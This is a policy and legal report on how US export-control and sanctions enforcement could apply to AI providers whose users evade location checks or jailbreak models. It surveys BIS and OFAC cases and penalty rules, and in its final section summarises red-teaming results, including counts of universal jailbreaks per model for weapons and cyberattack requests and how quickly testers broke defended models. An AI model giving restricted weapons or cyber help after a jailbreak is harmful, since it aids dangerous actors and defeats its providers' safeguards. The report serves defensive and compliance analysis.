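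Providers learn much more about their customers than a seller of lasers does, because they can log every conversation. If a provider switched off its monitoring to avoid discovering violations, BIS could call that self-blinding. A provider that had never built the monitoring would have a better argument, because BIS warns companies against cutting off information that arrives in the normal course of business, and its guidance doesn't require a company with no red flags to look for them.

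BIS has written one red flag specifically about AI. It concerned cloud companies that helped certain foreign customers train models covered by the export classification for model weights. BIS saw a substantial risk that such a customer would export the finished model without a license, making the cloud company an accomplice. The red flag did not cover people who merely use a model.

### Cadence and the customer with two names

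Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells tools for designing computer chips. In February 2015, BIS added one of Cadence's customers, China's National University of Defense Technology, to the Entity List. Companies need a license to supply organizations on the list with items subject to US export rules. The university had used American components in supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons work. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary continued to supply Central South CAD Center, which was the university under another name. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 sales and loans to the center, worth about $45 million, over the next five years.

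Much of the order describes what Cadence's employees had seen. The center's address in the customer database did not exist, but it closely resembled one on the university's campus. A few months after the listing, an employee told colleagues to be careful about which name they used for the customer, because the subject was "too sensitive." When the center's staff went to training events abroad, the subsidiary's invitation letters for them referred to the university. Technicians also could have seen Cadence hardware installed on the campus, which one of them called a "military based campus."

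Managers outside China also had reasons for doubt. In April 2020, a credit manager reported finding nothing about the center in English, and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million worth of goods to the center. Earlier, in January 2019, the company had asked the center for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved. Such a letter might have helped a company with no other reason for suspicion, but it could hardly outweigh what Cadence's own technicians had seen.

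Cadence's American lawyers discovered the connection in September 2020 and stopped the sales. The company then transferred some of the center's software and technology to a Chinese chip designer, Phytium, which one employee had described as "the same customer." BIS charged the transfer as a separate violation because Cadence had reason to know that the original exports were illegal.

For its civil case, BIS had to show only that Cadence had reason to know who the customer was. The Justice Department also accused Cadence and its subsidiary of conspiring to violate export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Cadence Pleads Guilty, Fined for Illegal Chip Design Tech Exports to China* (2025). A criminal conviction requires willfulness, which roughly means acting while knowing that the conduct is unlawful. The Department of Justice's summary of the criminal case, *United States v.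 Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, describes the exports as made despite knowledge of the alias and does not offer reason to know as a weaker alternative. The same emails and site visits could therefore support both a civil penalty and a criminal conviction.

More cases of this kind may follow. *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action*, an analysis by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, interprets the settlement as a response to members of Congress who complained in late 2024 that BIS was not using its full definition of knowledge.

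The last three charges against Cadence attracted less attention but are the most relevant to AI providers. Between 2016 and 2021, Mikron, Huawei and SMIC downloaded Cadence's software after being placed on the Entity List. Cadence had procedures for cutting off such customers, but "system-level gaps" left the downloads available. The three companies could not use most of the software because Cadence had withheld the license keys. BIS charged the downloads as violations anyway, without alleging that Cadence knew about them.

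Of the charges in BIS's Cadence and Exyte orders, these come closest to penalizing a company for a failed access control. They still differ from a safeguard bypass because BIS did not allege that any of the three had disguised itself. A download is also plainly an export, while it remains disputed whether using a model on a provider's server is one. Cadence admitted to the downloads along with 58 other charges and accepted a single civil penalty of $95.3 million, so it is impossible to tell what BIS would have done about the downloads alone.

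### Exyte and the unaffiliated distributors

Exyte, a German engineering group, was penalized for deliveries that other companies had made. In 2021 and 2022, its Chinese subsidiary helped build a chip factory for SMIC Beijing, which was on the Entity List. The subsidiary arranged for local distributors to supply the project with 884 flowmeters, pressure transmitters and other items, worth about $2.85 million. The items were too ordinary to appear on the main control list, but shipping them to a company on the Entity List still required a license.

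The distributors had no corporate connection to Exyte, as Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty on German Company* (2026) points out. BIS therefore charged Exyte with causing the transfers, much as the Commerce Department had charged Iran Air decades earlier. Exyte had itself investigated the transactions and reported them to BIS, but still had to pay $1.5 million.

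According to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, Exyte's subsidiary knew that SMIC Beijing would receive the goods but did not realize that US law required a license when a Chinese distributor delivered them to a Chinese customer. BIS blamed the group's inadequate compliance controls for the oversight. Because Exyte misunderstood the law and was not deceived about the facts, the case does not show that BIS will hold an AI provider responsible for everything its customers do.

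A few months later, BIS brought a similar case against Coastal, a semiconductor equipment manufacturer, alleging that it had sold about $400,000 worth of brushes and related products to two SMIC companies, mostly through distributors. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026) reports that, according to BIS, Coastal had no formal export compliance procedures or was unaware of the license requirement. BIS imposed a $1.7 million penalty.

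Sanctions law is less strict when goods reach a prohibited country through a third one. OFAC penalized Epsilon Electronics for 39 shipments of car audio and video equipment to a company in the United Arab Emirates, finding that Epsilon knew or should have known the goods were meant for Iran. In 2017, the D.C. Circuit accepted OFAC's broad reading of its rules but ruled that the agency had not justified its findings on five shipments, according to US Trade Monitor's *Appeals Court Says That Actual Arrival In Iran Is Not Necessary* (2017). Steptoe's *Epsilon Electronics*, a law firm analysis, emphasizes that the rule on sales through third countries does not impose strict liability, because the seller must at least have had reason to know where the goods were going.

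This distinction could produce odd results for AI. If a provider sells access to a reseller in Dubai who secretly passes it on to Iran, the provider could argue that it is liable only if it had reason to know this. If an Iranian user signs up directly and convincingly pretends to be in Dubai, the provider has supplied a service to Iran and may still be liable.

### Online services that let in the wrong users

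OFAC's cases against online services are a better guide to liability for user evasion than most export cases, because these services use the same kinds of location and identity checks as AI providers. Four recent settlements involved users in sanctioned countries or regions. In each, the company agreed to pay and no court reviewed OFAC's reasoning.

ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange, had no sanctions controls, so its users did not have to evade any. It processed more than 17,000 transactions for users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria between December 2016 and October 2018 (Willkie, 2025). According to DLA Piper's *OFAC sanctions enforcement in fintech and crypto* (2026), the company had its users' IP addresses, which usually show where a device is connecting from, but did not screen them. It had closed by the time it agreed to pay $750,000.

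Interactive Brokers, an online brokerage in Connecticut, asked customers where they lived and blocked connections from sanctioned places. More than 200 account holders in Iran, Cuba, Syria and Crimea still carried out nearly 12,000 transactions over five years. OFAC (2025) attributed this partly to a software bug, which the company had missed because it didn't test its blocking adequately. The company had also left Crimea off its block list until May 2019, and the Crimean city of Sevastopol until June 2021.

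Most of these customers had told Interactive Brokers that they ordinarily lived in places not under sanctions. Some may have lied, while others may have been traveling or have moved. OFAC did not need to determine which explanation applied to each customer, because IP addresses, in some cases combined with further research, indicated where the customers had been when they traded. OFAC found no sign of willfulness but concluded that the company had known of the conduct or had reason to know. The $11.8 million settlement also covered unrelated violations, such as transfers to sanctioned Russian banks.

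TradeStation, the Florida brokerage with 481 illegal trades, had two location blocks, and both failed through ordinary mistakes. After the company introduced new software for its mobile app in 2018, the block that ran when users logged in checked the address of TradeStation's own American server instead of the user's. The other block, a firewall, worked until June 2021, when an employee turned it off to install an update and forgot to turn it back on. It stayed off for almost a year.

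TradeStation's two ways of noticing the problem also failed. Its automated testing tool was useless because outside internet providers stopped the simulated connections before they reached the company. TradeStation abandoned the tool in November 2021 without replacing it. The company had also subscribed to daily alerts about blocked connections from sanctioned places, but an employee let the subscription lapse, and the compliance staff did nothing about the missing alerts for more than eight months.

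OFAC (2026) concluded that TradeStation had failed to show even "a minimal degree of caution or care." The company had two layers of protection, so this seems harsh, but OFAC had warned it earlier in 2021 about other faults in its location blocking. TradeStation paid $1.1 million over trades that had earned it less than $2,000.

Exodus, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency, is the only one of the four whose staff helped users evade a control. Its customers could trade through outside exchanges, one of which began blocking Iranian IP addresses in April 2018. Iranian users then asked Exodus for help, usually mentioning that they were in Iran. Twelve times, support staff explained that the exchanges were blocking Iran because of US law but still recommended a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to connect from somewhere else.

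Exodus's terms of use barred anyone in an embargoed country from using its software, but the company had not properly trained its staff on this rule and for much of the period had no practical way to enforce it. OFAC (2025) counted 254 violations, one for each time Exodus gave support to a user in Iran. It classed only the 12 VPN conversations as egregious, but these accounted for about 95% of the starting figure for the $3.1 million settlement. K2 Integrity's *OFAC Exodus Settlement*, a consultancy's commentary, points out that the case concerned support services, not direct transactions with sanctioned people. An AI provider's help desk could create the same problem.

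OFAC's complaints in these cases are mostly about carelessness. ShapeShift and Interactive Brokers had location data that they failed to use properly. TradeStation left a broken control alone for a year, and Interactive Brokers didn't add one of Crimea's main cities to its list until two years after it had added Crimea. Formally, OFAC considered this carelessness only in setting the size of the penalty, not in deciding whether a violation had occurred. In practice, it seems to reserve published penalties for companies that would also have struggled to defend themselves against a charge of negligence.

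### Careful companies and determined users

None of these BIS and OFAC settlements involved a determined user defeating controls that the agency considered reasonable. The Exodus users did hide their location, but the company helped them. OFAC has published many other settlements with online services, and one of them may be an exception. Still, if the agencies regularly penalized careful companies for being deceived, there would probably be some sign of it in the settlements discussed here.

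The most natural explanation is that officials prioritize cases that are easier to justify, and it is easier to justify a case against a company that ignored its own records than one against a company that did everything it reasonably could. Officials can also handle minor cases privately. The public knows about TradeStation's warning in early 2021 only because OFAC mentioned it when penalizing the company for later violations. Other companies may have received similar letters after a user deceived them, and some may have heard nothing.

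A less reassuring explanation is that the users who hide best are the hardest to discover. OFAC's case against Interactive Brokers depended on IP addresses, which would have been little use against a customer who always connected through a server in Germany. The published cases are therefore bound to include too many users who barely hid and too few who fooled a well-run system. An AI provider's conversation logs might expose more of the skilled evaders, because people tell chatbots a lot about where they live and work.

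The absence of such a case is also weak evidence of what the law permits. *Iran Air* still allows civil penalties for unwitting violations, and BIS held Cadence responsible for downloads that it never accused the company of knowing about. BIS could become less lenient without changing its regulations.

What officials consider reasonable can also change. In the TradeStation release, OFAC included VPN detection software among the controls a company might need. A provider that looks up each customer's IP address but doesn't try to detect VPNs might have seemed careful ten years ago, but may not now.

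### The subscriber in the embargoed country

The hypothetical subscriber from the start of this report connected through a foreign server, gave a false address and used a jailbreak to get restricted technical help. If that help counts as an export, BIS could bring a civil case against the provider without proving fault. OFAC could do the same if the sanctions on the subscriber's country cover AI services.

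Whether the provider had knowledge depends on what else it could see. If the false address matched the apparent location and nothing else looked odd, the provider could rely on what the subscriber had said. Payment details from the embargoed country would be a red flag. The provider might reply that nobody was aware of those details because no employee had ever looked at them in the database. Under the BIS definition this is a respectable argument, unless the company had deliberately avoided looking. OFAC would probably not accept it, since it faulted Interactive Brokers for failing to act on data in its own systems.

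Jailbreaks are harder to fit into the existing cases, none of which involved one. A single rejected request for restricted information means little, since students and journalists often ask strange questions. If one account spends a week trying different ways to get the same controlled design, BIS could reasonably call that a red flag about the user's purpose, even though it doesn't reveal the user's location. The provider would then have a duty to ask questions, and its classifier's records would show the date that duty began.

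Discovering the bypass also increases the provider's legal risk. Suppose engineers studying the jailbreak notice that the subscriber has mentioned living in the embargoed country. They fix the jailbreak within two days but leave the account open, because closing accounts is another team's job. BIS could attribute the engineers' knowledge to the company, so any restricted help the subscriber got after that would be much harder to excuse. If a manager who understood the law kept the account open for the subscription fee, prosecutors could consider a criminal case.

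## How large are export penalties, and what does self-disclosure save?

For each civil violation of the export rules, BIS can fine a company up to about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A company that reports its own violation faces a lower starting figure, and most that do so pay nothing. BIS designed this system for shipments with an invoiced price. For a thousand AI subscriptions at $20 each, the fine could be $20,000 or several billion dollars, depending on how officials classify the case and count the violations.

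### How BIS calculates a fine

ECRA set the maximum penalty at $300,000 or twice the transaction value, and the dollar figure rises with inflation. Peters (2026), testifying to a House subcommittee as the official in charge of export enforcement, put that figure at approximately $374,000 in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*. BIS can also revoke a company's licenses or forbid it to export. If offering a model to foreigners counts as exporting, a ban could cost a provider more than any fine, because the provider would lose every foreign customer.

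BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), a rule from September 2024, sets out the agency's current method and rewrote its guidelines for settling cases. The agency's list of later rule changes, which runs to September 2025, includes no amendment to those guidelines.

Officials first establish the transaction value, normally from the invoice. The director of BIS's enforcement office then decides whether the case is "egregious," meaning particularly serious. The upper limit of the base penalty depends on that decision and on whether the company reported itself:

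| | Ordinary case | Egregious case |
|---|---|---|
| Company reported the violation | Half the transaction value | Half the legal maximum |
| Company did not report it | The transaction value | The legal maximum |

If a company sells a $10,000 instrument to a prohibited buyer, the base penalty in an ordinary case is at most $10,000, or $5,000 if the company reported the sale. In an egregious case it can reach $374,000, or $187,000 with a report. For a $1 million machine, the limits are $1 million in an ordinary case and $2 million in an egregious one, and reporting halves both. When the item is cheap, the director's judgment of whether the company's conduct was egregious therefore affects the maximum penalty far more than whether the company reported the sale.

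Before 2024, BIS capped the base penalty in ordinary cases at $125,000 if the company reported the violation itself and $250,000 if it didn't. BIS dropped the caps because they kept penalties for large violations too low. A company that reported its own illegal $100 million sale would have faced a base penalty of at most $125,000. The maximum for the same sale is now $50 million.

In deciding whether a case is egregious, the director looks mainly at whether the company acted willfully or recklessly, what its managers knew or should have discovered through reasonable due diligence, and the harm to the purposes of the controls. Recklessness includes failing to take even minimal care. BIS can establish a violation without showing any fault, but a company's carelessness can still multiply the fine.

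Officials then adjust the base penalty up or down. A compliance program can count for or against the company, depending on how good it was and whether it uncovered the problem. Fixing the problem quickly lowers the fine, as do exceptional cooperation and evidence that BIS would probably have granted a license. The guidelines used to give percentages for some of these factors, such as up to 25% off for a first violation. BIS removed the percentages in 2024, saying that companies had drawn the wrong conclusions about the reductions they were entitled to. An AI provider therefore cannot predict how much its jailbreak testing would save it.

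BIS often doesn't seek a fine. According to the guidelines, many violations involve "no more than simple negligence or carelessness", and officials can frequently close such cases with a warning letter or no action if there are no aggravating factors. In somewhat more serious cases, BIS can order training and other improvements under threat of an export ban. It did this in November 2024 with M&M Wireless and three individuals, who had made false statements to undervalue exports and failed to keep proper records. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists 94 violations in that case and no fine.

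A provider that tested its model before release and fixed a jailbreak within two days would have a good argument for similar leniency. But the guidelines state that they give companies no right to a settlement or particular terms, so they are not a safe harbor.

### Applied Materials and the annual totals

In February 2026, Applied Materials, a large American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, and its Korean subsidiary agreed to a $252.5 million settlement with BIS. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), BIS alleged that they had reexported controlled equipment to a restricted Chinese company without authorization.

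The dispute was partly over whether US rules still applied to the equipment. Torres Trade Law, a law firm, reports that BIS rejected an argument based on "substantial transformation," a customs doctrine under which goods take on a new country of origin if they are processed enough abroad. BIS answered that the phrase "does not appear anywhere in the EAR." The company also agreed to two annual audits and further training.

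Peters told Congress that this was the maximum penalty the law allowed and the second-largest BIS had ever imposed without a parallel case by another agency. If the maximum was twice the transaction value, the equipment was worth about $126 million. Companies normally settle to pay less than the maximum, so BIS evidently saw little reason for leniency. An AI provider that misreads the export rules could not count on leniency either, though it would have a better excuse if it had relied on BIS's advisory opinions about remote access rather than on a test from another area of law.

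The Applied Materials settlement alone was more than twice the civil penalties BIS imposed in all of 2025, so annual totals are a poor guide to what a typical violator pays. Officials have also reported totals that seem to conflict but are compatible, because they cover different months and different kinds of payment. Torres Trade Law's review of recent enforcement reports a rise from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and quotes BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that too many businesses had treated export controls as "a cost of doing business." Peters put the 2025 total at $192 million.

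| | Calendar 2024 | Fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) | Calendar 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $10 million | $108 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $171 million | $216 million |
| Total | $16 million | $279 million | $324 million |

Peters's $192 million consists of the $108 million in civil penalties for fiscal 2025 and $84 million in criminal fines. He listed forfeitures and restitution separately, and including them brings the fiscal-year total to $279 million. The remaining gap of about $45 million is on the criminal side and comes from the different start and end dates.

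Cadence, which sold chip-design tools to a Chinese military university under another name, accounts for most of the 2025 penalties. BIS collected civil penalties through ten settlements in fiscal 2025, and Cadence's $95.3 million was 88% of the total. The other nine companies agreed to pay a combined $12.8 million. Cadence's $78.5 million criminal fine was also more than 90% of all the criminal fines.

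Forfeitures were just as concentrated. One man's $70.2 million forfeiture made up 86% of the fiscal-year total. His case involved helicopter parts sent to the Philippines, but he was charged with offenses such as aircraft fraud and employing uncertified mechanics, not with an export offense.

Adding up the announced penalties also overstates what companies paid. Cadence's civil penalty and criminal fine total $174 million, but Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, puts the combined resolution at $140 million. BIS had suspended half of its civil penalty until Cadence paid the criminal fine.

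Export penalties rose sharply from 2024 to 2025, but 2024 was a quiet year. JD Supra's *Enforcement of U.S. Trade Sanctions and Export Controls in 2023* reports that BIS imposed its highest penalty ever in 2023, so 2025 would stand out much less in a comparison with that year.

The nine smaller settlements give a better idea of what an ordinary company might pay. They range from $180,000 to $4.25 million and have little consistent relationship to the value of the goods. GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker, paid $500,000 over wafers worth $17.1 million, or about 3% of their value. Andritz paid exactly half the value of the industrial parts it had sent to Russia. Haas Automation, which makes machine tools, agreed to pay $1.5 million over parts worth $29,254, or about 51 times their value.

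### Proposals to raise the maximum

Peters told Congress that the current maximum was too low to deter violators. He compared it with the limit for arms exports, about $1.2 million per violation under a different law. A bill described in the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025) would raise the ECRA maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value. Under that limit, Applied Materials could have faced a penalty of about $505 million.

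A senator introduced a matching bill on June 24, and it went to committee, according to BillTrack50's *US S4883* (2026). A separate bill would give the government ten years to bring an export case, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a 44–0 vote for it in April. In September, the Washington think tank CSIS described legislation to raise the fines as still pending in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026). CSIS added that government training and outreach had slowed while penalties were rising. This is a problem for most AI providers because they are new to export law.

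### What a company has to report

A company that discovers a significant violation and wants credit for reporting it first sends BIS a short notice of what it suspects, as soon as possible. It then has 180 days to submit a full account, and BIS recommends that it review five years of transactions. The account should explain how the violations happened, identify everyone involved by name and address, and give the value and export classification of each item. The company attaches supporting documents and certifies that its statements are true. A false statement would be a further violation.

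An AI provider might struggle to supply some of this information. If a user signed up with a false identity, the provider may never learn the real name or address. It may have deleted old conversations to protect users' privacy, which would make a five-year review impossible. It would also have to say what it had exported, but the government has not settled whether the export is the model, access to the model, or the model's answer.

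BIS also gives credit for a disclosure only if it arrives before the government has learned substantially the same facts from someone else and opened an inquiry. In June 2026, the government heard about the Fable 5 bypass from outside Anthropic within days of the model's release. Outsiders find many jailbreaks, and a rival may have an incentive to report them. NYU's *Export Controls Experts Comment on Enhancements to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies* notes that BIS gives companies significant benefits for information about another company's violations.

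For minor or technical violations, BIS has a simpler procedure called the fast track. The company submits a short account without the five-year review, and can combine a quarter's violations in one report. On its guidance page, *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, BIS promises a warning or no-action letter within 60 days. The page's examples of such violations include harmless filing errors and records lost in a flood or a malware attack.

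A bypass would fit the fast track only if it involved no aggravating factors. The company has to explain why the violation was not reckless, why managers had no reason to know of it, and why it did no real harm to the purposes of the controls. A provider might be able to do this if a traveler used a chatbot to plan meals while visiting an embargoed country, but it would have little chance if a jailbreak had given controlled technical information to a foreign military laboratory. BIS tells companies to use the full procedure if they are unsure.

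Self-disclosure is voluntary, and failing to disclose is not normally a violation. Until April 2023, a company that did not disclose lost only the discount. BIS then announced that it would treat a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation as an aggravating factor, and it added this policy to the regulations in 2024. Such a decision can now increase the fine or lead BIS to bring charges where it would otherwise have sent a warning letter.

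The policy applies when a company uncovers a significant apparent violation and chooses not to report it, so it doesn't cover a provider that honestly failed to notice a bypass. But refusing to investigate is risky, because BIS regards that as "self-blinding," according to National Law Review.

A drafting slip in the 2024 rule makes it harder to predict how much not reporting a violation will raise a company's penalty. The rule made the decision not to report the new "Factor D" and moved the old Factor D, the company's individual characteristics, to E. But the passage on egregious cases still gives substantial weight to "Factor D" and labels it individual characteristics. BIS may not have decided how much a company's failure to report should count in judging whether a case is egregious.

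Disclosure can save more than half the base penalty. McGuireWoods' *BIS Continues Enforcement Policy Ramp Up* (2024) reports that BIS was prepared to suspend the entire penalty in an ordinary case if the company cooperated fully. In a criminal case, disclosure may lead to a non-prosecution agreement, according to a joint note by the Commerce, Justice and Treasury departments on the BIS website. Prosecutors and BIS have separate disclosure policies, so a provider that suspects a crime would have to consider both.

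### How many disclosures end in a fine

The best official figures on how self-disclosures are resolved date from fiscal 2005. According to an archived edition of BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* page, the agency found no violation in 55% of the disclosures it received and resolved that year, and sent a warning letter in another 42%. Winston & Strawn's *New Export Control Enforcement Guidance from BIS*, a law firm's summary of later guidance, similarly reports that less than 3% of disclosures have historically led to a civil penalty.

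Even for that period, the statistics are not entirely reliable. Export Law Blog could not reconcile two sets of figures in one article about disclosures from 2004 to 2006. One set showed 12, 18 and 28 disclosure cases that BIS had resolved administratively in those years, while the other showed only 8, 2 and 0 with administrative sanctions.

Lawyers described much the same pattern in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain* (2024). One, Pearce, said that the vast majority of disclosures end in warning letters and that most agents just want to get rid of them. Another, Poling, still advised companies not to rush to disclose every possible violation, partly because BIS had not made clear which violations it considers minor.

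The number of disclosures is harder to establish. BIS's annual report for fiscal 2025 counts warning letters, detentions and seizures but not self-disclosures. FreightWaves' *Self-disclosures continue to roll into BIS* reported around 2008 that the agency had received 92 since the start of its fiscal year. If that pace was typical, BIS was probably receiving at least a few hundred a year, but such an old, partial count is a weak guide to current numbers.

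More recent statements give growth rates without the underlying numbers. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self Disclosure Policy* reports that, as of April 2023, BIS had seen no material change in the number of disclosures since introducing the fast track in June 2022. But NYU reports that disclosures of potentially serious violations rose by nearly 80% in fiscal 2023. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Voluntary Self Disclosure Changes Codified* reports that significant disclosures rose by nearly 30% in the 12 months after BIS announced its policy changes. The two increases cover different periods and perhaps different categories. They suggest that more companies reported serious violations after BIS made it riskier not to disclose, but they don't show how many more.

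A provider reporting a serious bypass should not assume that its chance of a fine is 3%. That figure covers all disclosures, including the many about paperwork, and the exceptions tend to be the cases that matter most to national security. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, discusses three companies that reported themselves and still had to pay:

| Company | Value of the transactions | Penalty | Share of value |
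|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3% |
| Integra | $6.7 million | $3.3 million | 49% |
| Exyte | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% |

All three cases involved the semiconductor industry and either Russia or a Chinese company on the Entity List. The base penalty in a self-disclosed, non-egregious case is usually capped at half the transaction value. Exyte's penalty was slightly higher than that, so BIS must have increased the base penalty or treated the case as egregious. A jailbroken model that helped a Chinese military supplier would raise similar concerns, so these cases are probably more relevant to an AI provider than the thousands of corrected shipping forms.

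The firm calls the Exyte outcome unusual and asks whether BIS is becoming less lenient toward companies that report their own violations. It also notes that the agency had lost nearly all of its most experienced senior staff over the previous year. New officials might not follow the practices that produced the earlier statistics.

Most BIS cases do not end in a published settlement. In fiscal 2025, the agency sent 455 warning letters and reached ten settlements with fines, but its annual report describes only the settlements individually. The report gives no count of cases closed with no action. A careful provider deceived by a skillful user would most likely receive a warning letter or have its case closed with no action, so other providers could not learn from the case which precautions had satisfied the agency.

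BIS also considers earlier warning letters when it sets a penalty, and in 2024 it dropped a provision that had limited this review to the previous five years. A provider that received a warning in 2026 over a weak location check might therefore pay more for a similar failure in 2035.

### An illustration with $20 subscriptions

Imagine that 1,000 people in an embargoed country evade a provider's location block. Each pays $20 for one month and opens 20 sessions with the model. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that BIS could treat the access as an illegal export, which is itself in dispute. If the provider does not report the violations, the largest possible base penalties are:

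| How BIS treats the case | Calculation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 1,000 × $20 | $20,000 |
| Egregious, with one violation in total | 1 × $374,000 | $374,000 |
| Egregious, with one violation per account | 1,000 × $374,000 | $374 million |
| Egregious, with one violation per session | 20,000 × $374,000 | $7.48 billion |

Self-disclosure would halve each limit. In the ordinary case it would save at most $10,000, possibly less than the provider's lawyers would charge to review five years of records. If BIS considered the case egregious and counted every account as a violation, self-disclosure could save $187 million. The pending bill would raise the total limit in that case, before any halving, from $374 million to $1.2 billion.

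How BIS counts violations doesn't affect the penalty in an ordinary case, because dividing each $20 payment among 20 sessions leaves the total unchanged, but in an egregious case the penalty depends almost entirely on the count. Under the guidelines, BIS will generally charge only the most serious violation per transaction when a company settles early. The guidelines don't explain what counts as one transaction when a customer pays monthly and uses the service every day.

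Existing practice offers some support for counting violations by account. For leased items, BIS generally uses the value of the lease, and a subscription resembles a lease more than a series of separate sales. BIS also brought three charges against Cadence over software downloads by three restricted companies, apparently one for each company. But OFAC has counted much smaller units in sanctions cases. It counted each of TradeStation's 481 illegal trades as a violation, and each time Exodus gave support to a user in Iran.

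A jailbreak would also make violations hard to count. If the law controls the model's output, most of the 20,000 sessions might contain nothing illegal. One user might extract a controlled design over 40 messages, each containing a small part of it. BIS could count that as one export or 40, and its guidelines do not settle the question.

BIS also promises to consider when a single inadvertent error, such as misclassifying a product, causes many violations. A broken location block that let in all 1,000 subscribers would seem to qualify. A jailbreak that 1,000 people copied from a website is a harder case, because the provider could have fixed the flaw after the first few people used it. How quickly the provider learned of the jailbreak could affect both the number of charges and whether BIS considers the case egregious.

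The value of the transaction may also be uncertain. A paying subscriber's invoice shows $20, but a free account has no invoice, so BIS may consider the item's market value or the economic benefit to the company. The company gains very little from one free user, while a controlled technical design might be worth millions to the person who obtained it.

Hallewell Ventures agreed to pay $374,474 over a single charge of taking a Bombardier business jet from the Maldives to Russia without a license. That is apparently the flat maximum for one violation, but twice the price of such a jet would be far more, so BIS doesn't always base its penalty on the item's price.

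No company in the fiscal 2025 settlements faced a penalty close to the billions in the last row of the table. Haas Automation faced a possible penalty of more than $15 million for 42 violations and agreed to pay about a tenth of that. Coastal, the semiconductor equipment manufacturer, received a $1.7 million penalty for 18 violations, about a quarter of the maximum. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes that penalty as suspended.

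Such discounts are not guaranteed. LuminUltra, a maker of water-testing equipment, agreed to pay $685,051 for two violations involving goods worth $33,661. The penalty was more than 90% of the maximum. BIS had charged that the company knew the goods were going to Iran and made false statements about the export.

A provider could ask a judge to decide how to count subscriptions, but at considerable risk. If a company refuses to settle, BIS can add charges it left out of its proposal, and according to the guidelines, penalties are usually higher in settlements reached after litigation begins. The company most worried about BIS counting every session would therefore have the strongest reason to settle before a judge could rule on the question.

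## How well can providers prevent jailbreaks?

No AI provider has shown that it can prevent every jailbreak, but some prevent far more than others. If the law treated every jailbreak as a violation, even the most careful provider would eventually commit one. A more realistic standard would require the defenses that leading providers already use. Tests from 2026 give some idea of how well those defenses work.

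### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of leading models from four providers. The team combined 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A computer assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The team had 360 harmful requests to try the attacks on, divided equally among five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

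An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it got usable answers to at least 75% of the requests on one subject. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team began with a small sample and continued only with attacks that worked at least half the time.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
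|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical minimum because the team found no universal jailbreak of either model whose cost it could measure. All the costs assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random, so they are more useful for ranking the models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend. Even if a jailbreak did cost $14,000, that might discourage a casual attacker but not a foreign intelligence service.

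The test was also fairly easy to withstand because Timm and colleagues left out the more expensive methods that adapt to a model's responses, which can work well against the best-defended models. Their automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had also graded, so the true counts are probably higher. The team didn't check whether the dangerous answers were accurate, which matters if the legal question is how much a jailbreak helped someone. But none of these limitations easily explains a gap between 0 and 385.

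Newer models were not always more robust. The tester found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

### Why a clean result doesn't prove resistance

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, but according to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute had found one in April 2026 after less than six hours of testing. OpenAI may have fixed the flaw before FAR.AI ran its tests, or the institute's testers may have used better methods.

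GPT-5.6 Sol's clean record also ended quickly. Five days after FAR.AI announced its results, its chief executive, Adam Gleave, and a fellow researcher reported that someone had found a universal jailbreak of that model for help with cyberattacks (Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). CNAS cites Anthropic's report that the British institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, more autonomous tasks within days. At the end of June, Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

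Good test results can also go out of date. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak of its latest defenses in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, although they found narrower ones. The next month, the British institute introduced a new method that made jailbreaks easier to discover. That method would weaken the case of a provider that relied on its January results in a dispute over a March jailbreak.

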